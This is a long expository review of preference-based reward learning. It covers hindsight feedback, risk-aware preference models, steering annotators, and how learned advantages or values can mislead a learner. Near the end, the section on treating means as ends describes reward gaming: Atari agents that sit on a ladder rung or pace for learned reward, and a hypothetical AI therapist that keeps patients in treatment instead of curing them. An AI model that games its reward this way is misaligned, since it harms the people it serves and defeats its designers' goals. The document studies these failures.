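| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was leading many of them into bad purchases. That chatbot's first ratings had no detectable relation to true utility (p = 0.47), so they reflected what people expected or how pleasant the conversation was. The same people gave much lower ratings once they knew the result. This is direct evidence that people give different ratings to predicted and actual results. It does not cover the feedback used in training, all of which came from a language model.

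Customers had good reason to rate the advice lower after seeing the result, because the television's resolution was fixed before the chatbot answered and the result showed that the chatbot's claim was false. The fall in ratings therefore isn't outcome bias. A single result shows much less about the advice when it depends on luck. Suppose a chatbot recommends either the safe action or the gamble that pays 11 or −10, and an annotator compares the two recommendations after seeing one result of each. She prefers the gamble when it wins, which is half the time, and the safe action when it loses. She would do the same if the gamble paid 9 instead of 11, so even thousands of such comparisons would barely show whether the gamble is worth taking. To judge that, she would need to see the average of many simulated results, or the odds.

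Liang and colleagues also calculated how much hindsight is enough. If an annotator sees $N$ further steps, the rewards she hasn't seen can change the difference between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 9 at $N = 0$, about 1.1 at $N = 20$ and about 0.05 at $N = 50$. A customer finds out quickly whether a television has the right resolution, but someone choosing a course of study may wait years for the result. The simulation needn't be perfect, because what the chatbot tells the customer can't influence the simulation's errors. When the small model simulated the results itself, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

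### When caution looks like reward

Even an annotator who knows the odds may not rate options by their expected reward. In Baron and Hershey's second gamble, both options were worth $100 on average, but people rated the certain $100 at about 15 and the gamble at about −3, averaged over the results. They even rated the certain $100 above a gamble that had won.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, released in July 2026, examine what happens when a learner overlooks this. They model the annotator with cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between risks. It first transforms each gain or loss $x$:

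$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\eta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, $\alpha = \eta = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, a gain of 11 counts as about 8 and a loss of 10 as about −17. An annotator who weighs gains and losses this way turns down Knox and colleagues' gamble, although it is worth 0.5 on average. A learner that assumes she maximizes expected reward must infer that the loss is worse than −10 or the prize is smaller than 11.

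The theory also transforms probabilities, using the function

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is here a measure of distortion and not the discount factor. In the more risk-sensitive of the two profiles that Tung and colleagues tested, $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a 1% chance of a collision counts like a chance of about 12%. A learner that takes the 1% at face value can explain her caution only by making the collision about 12 times as bad as she thinks it is.

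The researchers tested this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. For each action, they simulated 50 possible results and scored them on features such as progress, clearance and collisions. Artificial annotators then compared the actions. When the annotators followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed they followed expected reward kept choosing worse actions even as the number of comparisons grew, while a learner that also estimated their attitude to risk improved steadily. When the annotators did follow expected reward, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate. The study involved no human annotators, so it doesn't establish how large the problem is in practice.

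It is also debatable which part of the annotator's caution a learner should correct. If losses matter more to her than gains of the same size, a larger penalty for them is a fair description of what she wants. This part of prospect theory can satisfy Marklund and Van Roy's first axiom, since a reward function can assign −17 to the loss. The distorted probabilities can't satisfy it, because no single penalty fits them at every level of risk. An annotator who treats a 1% risk as 12% treats a 50% risk as about 43%. If a learner infers the penalty from her reaction to rare collisions, the penalty will be far too large when a collision is likely.

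## How the question, the training and the setting change what people express

In the delivery game, regret fitted people's preferences better than partial return did, but people gave those preferences on one kind of screen, after one kind of practice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and two colleagues, examines how much the answers change when these conditions change. Engineers usually look for a preference model that fits people, but the researchers suggest they could also choose a model and then get people to answer in the way it assumes. The aim is to change how a person turns her underlying rewards into an answer without changing the rewards themselves.

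In each of the paper's five experiments, participants first learned what everything in a simple game was worth, as in the original delivery study. The researchers then compared a control group with groups they had tried to influence towards one preference model. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched a noise-free version of the model, which always picks the clip with the better score. The first figure is for the control group and the second for the influenced group.

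| What the researchers changed | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Wording, in a game with chance | not tested | 65.9% → 61.2% |

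In the first four control groups, regret matched 7 to 15 percentage points more answers than partial return did. People therefore seem to have a default in these games that is closer to regret, but some of the changes moved them far from it.

### Numbers on the screen

In the first experiment, participants watched pairs of clips from the delivery game and answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 saw each clip's partial return, labelled as its score. Another group of 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw only the clips. All three groups had seen these numbers while practising, and the researchers didn't tell anyone to use them when comparing clips. The display still shifted answers strongly towards whichever statistic it showed (p < 0.01 for both). Reward functions learned from the answers of the two groups shown a statistic also led to near-optimal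 driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers.

An interface can display these numbers only if someone already knows the reward function, in which case there is no need to collect preferences. The researchers therefore present the experiment as a proof of concept. It also gives some idea of how much an interface can influence people's answers, since people who were shown the regret still disagreed with it in about a quarter of their answers.

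### Teaching people a rule

The second experiment is closer to something an engineer could use. Ten people in each group compared 50 pairs of clips with no numbers on the screen. Beforehand, one group had learned to calculate the partial return, or "score so far", and another the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both groups practised on other maps and got feedback on whether their preferences followed the rule. The researchers also told them how not to choose. For example, they told the second group not to pick a path merely because its score so far was higher.

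The final question also differed between groups. The trained groups were asked which path had the higher "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", while the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" In the corridor, someone judging by the score so far should call segments A and B equal, while someone judging by the biggest possible final score should choose A.

The second rule leaves out the value of the start cell. Both clips in every pair started in the same cell, so the rule agrees with regret here, and the experiment can't distinguish regret from reward plus end value. This also limits what we can conclude from the control groups' default, because the later experiments used pairs built in the same way.

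Both kinds of training moved answers towards the intended model (p < 0.01). These p-values are probably too small, because the tests count each answer as a separate observation although each group had only ten people. The groups may also differ in more than their training, because the researchers replaced participants who failed a comprehension or attention check. This removed nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group.

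The training seems to have changed the rule people used, rather than simply teaching them more about what things in the game were worth. The researchers give good reasons to think so. Everyone they kept had passed the comprehension test, and better knowledge of the rewards should have improved the fit of both models. Instead, the people trained on partial return matched the regret model worse than the control group did.

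Answers that matched the preference model better didn't always produce better learners. Training people on regret improved the reward functions fitted with the regret model, but those fitted with partial return often failed, even on answers from people trained to follow partial return. The likely cause is partial return's known problem with tasks of variable length. This time the researchers had sampled the clips' actions at random, so there were too few useful comparisons with a clip that finishes early. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early, the fitted reward functions led to good driving more often.

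### Carrying the rule to a new game

In practice, annotators would have to learn a rule in one setting and apply it in another, since the rewards of the real task are unknown. In a third experiment, participants therefore learned the rule in the delivery game and then moved to a new game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth past asteroid fields and gold nuggets. The new game had different rewards, which participants learned before comparing clips.

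Only the partial-return rule carried over, matching 86% of the trained group's answers compared with 60% of the control group's. Training on regret made no detectable difference.

The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and these participants had to learn it and then learn a second game. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The regret group also rated its own skill at working out the statistic lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05), and neither had appeared when training and testing used the same game.

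These ratings fit a hard calculation better than they fit fatigue, since 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. The researchers also give a simpler explanation, that there was little room for improvement. The control group already matched regret in 73% of its answers, and in the earlier experiments neither training nor displaying the regret had raised the figure above 76%. They suggest that future training should encourage people to judge regret by intuition, which seems to come naturally, instead of by arithmetic.

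With both rules, the learned reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's. This is puzzling for regret, because the answers hadn't become more consistent with the model. The researchers judged these improvements from graphs, without a statistical test, so some may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Teaching a rule takes time, and an idea like "score so far" is hard to apply to something like a chatbot's reply. The fourth experiment therefore changed nothing but the question. The researchers proposed several wordings and chose between them by ranked-choice vote. Each of three groups of nine people then answered one question about clips from the delivery game:

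- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (meant to encourage partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (meant to encourage regret)

The question about immediate outcomes moved answers modestly towards partial return (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.69), and the share of answers matching regret fell slightly. Both questions led to better reward functions than the control question. The samples are very small, and the researchers had to exclude 33 of 60 people. They stopped at nine per group because they couldn't find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the comprehension test.

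A null result for the regret wording could mean that the wording had no effect, or that people asked for their preference were already judging decisions. A game with luck could help distinguish these explanations, and the fifth experiment made one by adding tunnels to the delivery map. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another, chosen at random, with no extra penalty. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, wherever the van comes out.

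Each group of ten people answered the control question, the question about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last question was meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, because it draws attention to where the van ends up. Neither the second nor the third question significantly shifted answers towards the model it was meant to encourage (p = 0.41 for regret and 0.88 for change in expected return). The match with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% with the question about decision-making, though this could easily be chance.

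The only significant effect was an unintended one, in which the question about where to start moved answers towards regret (p < 0.05). The researchers take this as evidence that wording can influence people in a game with chance, and it does suggest that. But they had no reason to expect this particular effect, and it is one of several comparisons on small groups, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it. The question about where to start improved the learned reward functions under its own model, while the decision-making question had mixed results.

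The control group's answers bear on whether people judge decisions or results when nobody steers them. Change in expected return matched 67.8% of these answers and regret matched 65.9%, a difference too small to favour either model. The two models can give different predictions only when at least one of the clips shows the van entering a tunnel, so a test with many more such clips could be far more informative.

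### When people know that an AI is learning

The researchers in those experiments set out to influence people, but just knowing that an AI will learn from an answer can change it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) found this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers between $1 and $6, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 or less could cost them at most 15 cents.

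In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session with a larger bonus. A control group of 103 people heard nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01), but accepted fair offers about as often as the control group.

These people might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment, with more than 300 people, therefore added a group who knew that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001), and about as often as people training an AI for themselves (p = 0.69). Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will give up money to make an AI fair, but they note that participants may have hoped others would return the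 favour, and that higher stakes might change the result. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam with every offer to remind them that an AI was learning, and this may have made them feel watched.

People who change their behaviour to train an AI can keep the new behaviour after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their choices to teach an AI fairness. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When people played again, two or three days later according to Government Technology, they kept to their new behaviour even though the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit.

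Rejecting an offer in this game means giving up money, but people who are training an AI also use rejection to communicate with it, much as Ho and colleagues' teachers used treats. A learner that takes these rejections as ordinary choices will overestimate how much money people give up for fairness when no AI is learning from them. That is an error if the aim is to predict people, but the altered choices may be better evidence of how people want an AI to behave. Even a well-measured answer therefore has to be interpreted in light of what the person thought it was for.

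### Annotation as a survey

Annotators who compare a chatbot's replies usually receive principles to apply, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies "alignment discretion", the room annotators have to decide which behaviour is better under these principles. It compares annotators to judges, who also have to apply abstract rules that conflict or are vague. Suppose a user says she feels tired, and one reply offers advice while another tells her to see a doctor. The first may be more helpful and the second more cautious, so the choice depends on which principle the annotator puts first.

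Buyl and colleagues found that annotators for two widely used human preference datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily, including by going against the listed principles. Calling a choice arbitrary depends on someone else's judgement of which reply each principle favours, and the annotator may have had a reason that the list doesn't cover. Either way, the answers reflect the annotators' own priorities as well as the written instructions.

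D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting such preferences is a form of survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgements. They also see it as content moderation, because the result determines what a model may say. They find that current practice falls short of the standards of survey research on several points, including whether the questions measure what they are supposed to, which population the raters represent, and how the answers are combined. Developers tell raters what counts as good behaviour, and then filter out or merge their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues base this on a critical reading of public documents, mainly OpenAI's since 2017, and conclude, among other things, that such documents disclose too little.

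Survey researchers have long known that an answer may have no opinion behind it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this to annotation and distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but has to answer anyway, for instance when rating a routine greeting.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, so it may change with the wording.
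- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the question, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and it predicts what the person does.

Constructed preferences make it particularly hard to find one quantity behind both ratings and comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. No single score per option can produce both answers. The order of presentation can matter too, so Dandekar and colleagues avoided words such as "left", "right", "first" and "second" in their survey about driving clips.

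Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks such as repeating a question later, rewording it or reversing the order of the options. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's view of what is harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of annotators therefore matters a great deal, but the removed answers were not necessarily noise, since inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply, probably express stable preferences.

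### Fit the model to people, or people to the model?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for influencing how people answer because no preference model will describe their answers perfectly. People differ from one another, and many influences on their answers are hard to model. Even a perfect model might be impractical to use. Regret, for example, takes much more computation than partial return. If an engineer can get people to answer by partial return, she can use the simpler algorithm without misinterpreting their answers.

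The argument for fitting the model to people is that influencing them takes effort and the effect may not last. The regret training did not carry over to a new game, and one of the reworded questions pushed people towards the wrong model. If people's preferences already tend to follow the regret model, assuming that model requires the least influence.

Instructed answers may also no longer express what people care about. In the same-game training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 among those taught regret and 4.2 among those taught partial return. The partial-return group still followed its rule in three quarters of its answers. Ghafouri and colleagues' checks wouldn't reveal this problem, because a person who applies a rule faithfully gives consistent answers whether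 or not she agrees with it.

The researchers' reply distinguishes a person's rewards from the way she turns them into an answer. Someone who reports which clip has the higher score so far is still reporting on her own rewards, even though she isn't saying which clip she would choose. If the learner is told which question she answered, it can infer what she wants. An annotator who calls segments A and B equal by this rule may still want the learner in cell 5, and her answers to other comparisons, such as one in which a clip finishes early, can reveal that.

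This reply is mathematically sound, but the experiments can't show that it holds for real annotators. The researchers had taught participants the rewards, so participants could add them up. Someone judging how politely a robot moves through a crowd has no such list of amounts. If she is asked only about immediate outcomes, she may construct an answer on the spot, and nobody can check it against a known reward. But leaving annotators uninstructed isn't a real alternative, because they would still be answering some particular question, and developers of language models already tell them what "good" means.

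Engineers may not have to choose a single question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of preferences, each designed for a different preference model. A learner would infer from answers about outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from answers about decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake. It would need both kinds of answers to learn what the person values and how she thinks it should act, and it could combine them only if each answer was recorded with the question she was asked.

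## What a learner acquires when it misreads the signal

A learning algorithm has to assume which question an annotator was answering, even when nobody knows. Most algorithms assume that she compared partial returns. In 2023, Knox and colleagues found that if people actually judge by regret, such an algorithm learns an estimate of the optimal advantage and uses it as a reward.

Both preference models score a segment by adding up one number per step, so if annotators judge by regret, the numbers that reproduce their choices are optimal advantages, even if the engineer calls them rewards. In the corridor, the learner should acquire a reward of −1 for every step, but it acquires 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left. (A step left from cell 1 gets −1, because the learner stays in place and wastes only one step.) A standard reinforcement learner then sums these numbers over time.

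### Why the exact advantage does no harm

If the estimate is perfect, the mistake doesn't change the best policies. Knox and colleagues prove this as follows:

1. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and no action has a positive one. With these numbers as rewards, no return can be above 0.
2. A learner that always takes a best action receives 0 at every step. The highest possible return from every state is therefore exactly 0.
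3. The action value under the new reward is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state, which is 0:

$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

4. A learner that maximizes this value takes the action with the highest optimal advantage, which is also a best action under the true reward.

The discount factor disappears in the third step because it multiplies zero. A learner with a discount factor of 0 had no reason to go right under the corridor's own reward, but with the advantage as its reward, it goes right at any discount factor. The way the annotator weighs the future still helps determine the advantages, but the engineer can no longer change the best policy by choosing a different discount factor.

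Using the advantage as a reward also makes learning easier. A "shaped" reward guides the learner along the way instead of only at the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that an engineer can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, without changing the best policies. They recommended the optimal state value as a particularly good $\Phi$. With that choice, a step right from cell 3 of the corridor has a reward of −1 − 1 + 2 = 0, and a step left has −1 − 3 + 2 = −2. These are the optimal advantages, and Knox and colleagues show that the same holds in general. In 100 simulated grids, a standard reinforcement learner learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 artificial preferences than from the true reward, and faster still from exact advantages (p < 0.00003 for both).

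This learning is unnecessary, though, because a program that knows the optimal advantages can take the action with the highest one, much as TAMER does with predicted feedback. Using the exact advantage as a reward leads to the same behaviour but wastes computation and practice. More recently, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* cites this equivalence to justify applying the usual partial-return method to preferences based on regret.

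### A constant that the comparisons don't reveal

The proof requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, and comparisons between segments of equal length can't guarantee that. Suppose the fitted scores in the corridor are all 1.5 too high, so that a step right scores +1.5 and a step left scores −0.5. Segment A, with two steps right, scores 3 instead of 0, and segment B, with two steps left, scores −1 instead of −4. The difference is still 4, so the model still gives a probability of 0.98 that an annotator prefers A. No comparison of equal-length segments can show that the scores are too high.

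However, the two sets of scores lead to opposite behaviour when the learner treats them as rewards. One step left and one step right now add up to +1, so a learner with a discount factor of 1 can collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth between two cells. Finishing from cell 4 would earn it only 1.5, so it never finishes. A generous teacher produced the same rewards in the earlier example of a positive reward cycle, but the annotators here were not giving rewards.

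If the scores are too high by $c$, each trip around the loop earns $2c - 2$, so the learner finishes if $c$ is below 1 and paces forever if it is above 1. Walking into the wall in cell 1 earns $c - 1$ per step, so the threshold is the same.

Scores that are too low do no harm in this corridor, but they can do harm when the learner is supposed to keep going. In the version where every step earns +1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the best policy is to wander forever. Each step of wandering has an optimal advantage of 0, and entering cell 5 has an optimal advantage of −9. If every score is too low by $c$, wandering forever is worth $-10c$ and finishing from cell 4 is worth $-9 - c$. When $c$ is above 1, finishing is worth more, so a learner in cell 4 ends a task it should have continued.

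Neither error affects a program that just takes the highest-scoring action, because adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

### How loops decide whether the learner finishes

Real estimates usually have errors that vary from place to place. Knox and colleagues propose that whether the learner finishes then depends on the loop with the highest total score. If that total is positive, a learner that treats the scores as rewards will never finish. If it is negative, the learner will always finish, because looping forever would lower its total reward without limit.

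They used this to predict when such a learner does worse than a simpler program that takes the highest-scoring action. In a task that should end, the learner should do worse if a loop has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it should do at least as well as the simpler program, which can go in circles if a score is mistaken. In a task that should go on forever, both predictions are reversed.

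The test used 90 small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 artificial preferences, segments of one or two steps, and annotators with or without noise. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the predicted direction, and in the remaining two both methods were close to optimal.

These figures are less independent than they look, because the hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. The argument behind the hypothesis is close to a proof for tasks without chance or discounting, so the high success rate isn't surprising. The 1,005 ties are encouraging, but no grid had more than ten cells. Knox and colleagues also haven't worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative, so an engineer can't assume a new task will be one of the harmless cases.

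### Adding steps after the end

Knox and colleagues' remedy for partial return, which extends segments past the end of the task with a reward of 0, can also reveal this constant. Suppose the learner in segment D steps from cell 4 into cell 5 and stays there for the second step. An annotator who judges by regret is indifferent between A and D, since neither contains a bad decision. The correct advantages give both segments a score of 0. The advantages that are too high by 1.5 give A a score of 3 and D a score of 1.5, which predicts that annotators prefer A with probability 0.82. Annotators instead choose each segment half the time, so the fit moves the constant towards 0.

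In 30 simulated grids, adding such segments brought the highest score in each state closer to 0 at every dataset size. The effect was larger with more data, but it never removed the error completely. Learners that used the scores as rewards performed poorly without these segments. Knox and colleagues warn that even with them, an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the task often remains.

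A more direct remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state, so that the best action gets exactly 0. In the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. The researchers still advise against it because it can ruin the reward learned from annotators who do judge by partial return. In the corridor, such annotators would teach the learner a reward of −1 for both directions. The subtraction would change both to 0, leaving the learner no reason to finish.

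An engineer can use steps after the end of an episode without knowing whether annotators judge by partial return or by regret, which is a good argument for continuing to assume partial return. The fitted function is a reward if they judge by partial return and an advantage if they judge by regret. Both lead to the best policy as long as the constant is right, which may explain why the standard method works well despite fitting people's answers poorly. In slides for a 2024 talk, however, Knox and colleagues answer "No!" to the question of whether to use the learned advantage as a reward, though they add that the results are not as bad as they would have expected.

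Preserving the best policy also helps only if the learner can follow it. In Dandekar and colleagues' cliff road example, the advantages are accurate for a perfect driver but not for the car in training. Correcting the constant cannot change that.

### Which mismatches still give the right goal

Marklund and Van Roy compared three ways an annotator might judge with three assumptions a learner might make. They imagined unlimited comparisons between segments of every length and asked whether the learned reward would rank policies as the annotator does. For the optimal advantage cases, they assumed the learner knows how the task works.

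| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes optimal advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Right goal | Can be wrong | Right goal |
| Optimal advantage, with true beliefs about the task | Right goal | Right goal | Right goal |
| Optimal advantage, with false beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Bootstrapped return, with true or false beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Right goal |

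The partial-return assumption works in the second row for two reasons. The unlimited data include comparisons between segments of different lengths, which reveal the constant, and the policies are compared over endless futures, where adding the same amount to every reward does not change their ranking. Neither reason applies to an engineer who has only equal-length clips from a task that can end, so in practice the constant can be wrong.

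The second row holds for more than optimal advantages. Marklund and Van Roy prove that advantages over any fixed policy $\bar\pi$ also preserve the ranking of policies. If $\tilde r$ is a reward function made up of these advantages, then for every policy $\pi$

$$V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}(s) = V^{\pi}_{r}(s) - V^{\bar\pi}_{r}(s)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. In the corridor, the advantages over coin-tossing for a straight walk from cell 1 are 1, 3, 5 and 7. They add up to 16, which is the true return of −4 minus the coin-tosser's −20. Each round of pacing back and forth on the way would still lower the total by 2 points. Adding up policy-dependent feedback is therefore safe in principle, but only if the feedback is exact and the teacher keeps comparing with the same policy instead of raising the standard as the learner improves.

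An annotator's false beliefs are a problem for all three learners. The annotator who wrongly thinks that a step left from cell 1 leads straight into cell 5 also thinks that going left is the best decision in cells 1 and 2, with an optimal advantage of 0. A learner that uses her advantages as rewards goes left from cell 2 and then walks into the wall in cell 1 forever, since each attempt has a reward of 0 and turning round has a negative one. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return does the same, because it can explain her answers perfectly with these rewards and end values of 0.

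In the top row, people add up rewards but the learner assumes they are judging advantage, which can lead it to act badly. Marklund and Van Roy use a task with a good state and a bad state, in which the learner can stay or move. In the good state, staying gives a small negative reward and moving gives zero. In the bad state, both actions give a reward of −1. An annotator who compares single steps by reward prefers moving out of the good state to staying in it. A learner that assumes this preference reflects later consequences moves to the bad state and receives −1 on the next step. In the corridor, the same annotator has no preference between left and right, so a learner that assumes advantage concludes that both are equally good.

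In the bottom row, a learner that assumes partial return confuses the reward for a step with the value of the state it led to. Suppose one action earns 0 and ends in a state the annotator values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and ends in a state she values at −1. She prefers the first because its reward and end-state value add up to 1, while the second's add up to −0.5. If the engineer happens to show her many such pairs, the learner wrongly concludes that the first action has the higher reward. This can happen even when her values are correct.

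The bootstrapped return assumption gives the right goal in every row where another assumption does, because it is more flexible, but it requires the learner to estimate a second function.

### Rewards that treat means as ends

The mismatch in the bottom row can do far more harm than a few misjudged actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines a learner that confuses reward with value and so treats a step towards the goal as something worth having for itself. Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by a degree $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Apart from scale and a constant, the learned reward is

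$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the stepping stone −1 and the goal a large reward $M$. A learner that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches the stepping stone. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which always returns it to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and its average reward per step is

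$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 50 instead of −1. That is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the learner can collect it at every step by staying put. It does so because going round would earn only about 10 per step by the learned reward. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve. With these numbers, a $\beta$ of slightly more than 1.1% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the degree of confusion, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ can together produce the worst possible result.

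A standard learning method can produce complete confusion ($\beta = 1$). Suppose annotators in the corridor compare single steps from the same cell, judging each by its reward plus end value. From cell 3, they compare moving to cell 4 (value −1) with moving to cell 2 (value −3). A learner that assumes partial return and attaches a reward to each cell must make cell 4's reward 2 points higher than cell 2's. Similar comparisons from the other cells fix the remaining differences, so the learned rewards for cells 1 to 5 are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, plus an unknown constant $c$. Pacing between cells 3 and 4 then earns $2c - 3$ per round trip, so the learner never finishes if $c$ is above 1.5.

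Value is a worse substitute for reward than advantage is. A learner that treats values as rewards is rewarded each time it gets close to the goal, so it can collect more reward by approaching repeatedly. Exact optimal advantages prevent this because they never add up to more than zero over a round trip.

The three-state example combines two conditions that make this dangerous. The learner can't often return to high-reward states, and it can easily stay in a state with high value but low reward. Marklund and colleagues find the same combination in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key needed to complete the level. The trained program stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. In Private Eye, it moved back and forth under the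 window where a suspect was hiding. The second case is less clear, because the learned reward also seems to have been high for near misses.

These games suggest that the problem is real, but they don't establish how common it is. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards won't be exact mixtures of reward and value. Their most practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats compulsive hand-washing by asking patients to wait a minute before washing, then longer and longer. If its training rewards the first short delays, and cured patients stop coming, it could get the most reward by repeating the short delays and never curing anyone. A provider would notice and correct this, but the same fault could then appear at another stage of the treatment.

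### Was the person trying to teach?

A learner can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study this with demonstrations, where a robot infers the reward from a person's actions. A literal person does what is best for herself, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching.

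Suppose a robot assigns probability 1/2 to being allowed to walk on the grass, then sees a person take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to 0. The literal robot learns less than it could have if she was in fact teaching, and the pedagogic robot may become certain of something false if she was just walking.

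Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every task where the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$:

$$U(\text{ped. } H, \text{ped. } R) \ge U(\text{ped. } H, \text{lit. } R) \ge U(\text{lit. } H, \text{lit. } R) \ge U(\text{lit. } H, \text{ped. } R)$$

Here $H$ is the person and $R$ is the robot. The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that takes a pedagogic person literally therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one.

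They then used demonstrations from 60 online participants in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants moved across grids with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants, the literal group, earned points only for their own moves. The others, the teaching group, knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and also received that person's points as a bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot guessed the reward function less accurately from the literal group than the literal robot did from the teaching group.

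Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. Many of these people apparently didn't teach in the way it assumed. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people acting for themselves, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. In simulations, this mixture of styles reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. That explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one.

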